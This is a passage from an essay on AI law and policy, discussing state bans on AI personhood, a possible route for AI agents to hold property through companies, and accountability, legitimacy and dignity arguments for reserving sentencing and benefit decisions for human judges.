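Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate* reports that lawmakers and legal experts fear companies would use AI personhood to evade responsibility. This fear justifies a ban whether or not machines can think. A legislature can repeal its own statute, so The Regulatory Review overstates its objection that the laws close the question permanently, although AI Frontiers is right that repeal is often difficult. AI Frontiers also points out a possible way around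 the enacted bans, which don't address whether AI agents may run a company. If they may, an AI system could own property and make contracts through the company without being a legal person itself.

### Keeping some acts for people

A legislature could reserve an act for humans while admitting that a machine might do it as well or better. Such a rule might read: "Only a human judge may sentence a person to prison, whatever a machine is able to do." New evidence about machine minds would not undermine the rule, because it does not depend on any claim about them. Its defenders appeal to accountability, legitimacy or dignity, and each of these arguments is harder to defend if machines judge more accurately than humans.

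If human judges got 8% of disability appeals wrong and an AI system got 3% wrong, a country with 100,000 appeals a year would make 5,000 more mistakes annually by keeping the work for humans. Some of the people affected would lose money they need for food and rent, so a legislature that reserves these decisions for humans should be able to say what those people get in return.

Accountability means that somebody must explain a decision and can lose their job over it. That person doesn't have to decide every case. A minister can answer for a system's results, just as a hospital answers for its scanners. An official who signs decisions that she can't improve is accountable only in name. Accountability is therefore a reason to publish error rates, name the person in charge and let people appeal to someone with the power to correct mistakes.

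Average accuracy can also hide a serious injustice. The Law Commission notes that a biased system used across government may affect far more people than a biased official. If all 3,000 of the system's mistakes fell on 5,000 claimants with irregular work histories, it would get 60% of their cases wrong while outperforming humans overall. This is a good reason to send those claimants to human judges, if the judges do better with them, but not to keep the other 95,000 appeals for humans.

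A line based on legitimacy holds up better as machines become more accurate, because some decisions have no correct answer independent of who makes them. Even if a model could predict every election perfectly, or pick more competent governments than voters do, people would still have reason to vote, because an election gives the winners authority that a model can't. In a criminal trial, whether the defendant fired the gun has a correct answer, but how many years the crime deserves is partly a choice about what the community will tolerate. A system trained on past sentences can match judges' earlier choices, but that doesn't make its sentence more accurate than one that departs from them. A parliament can still authorise machines to sentence people, so legitimacy is a reason for the public to decide whether to allow this, but doesn't determine what they should decide.

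Defenders of the dignity argument say that a person facing prison should be able to address someone who understands what prison means. This depends on the claim that machines lack understanding, which the policy defence was supposed to avoid. A better argument is that judges could themselves be sentenced under the law they apply. That remains true however capable machines become, but it will not console an innocent prisoner whom a more accurate system would have acquitted.

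One way to test the dignity argument is to let the affected person choose. If a claimant prefers the system with the lower error rate, forcing her to use a human judge does not seem to respect her. Most patients would likewise want the best reader of their scans, so dignity gives little support to a human monopoly on diagnosis. A defendant's preference counts for less in a criminal trial, because victims and the public also have an interest in who convicts and punishes.

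A legislature could let an automated system grant benefit claims but require a human to make any refusal. Most successful claimants would get a quick answer, and nobody would lose their income without a person considering the case. The state would pay for some mistaken grants, and the rule would not protect claimants if officials approved every recommended refusal without reading it.
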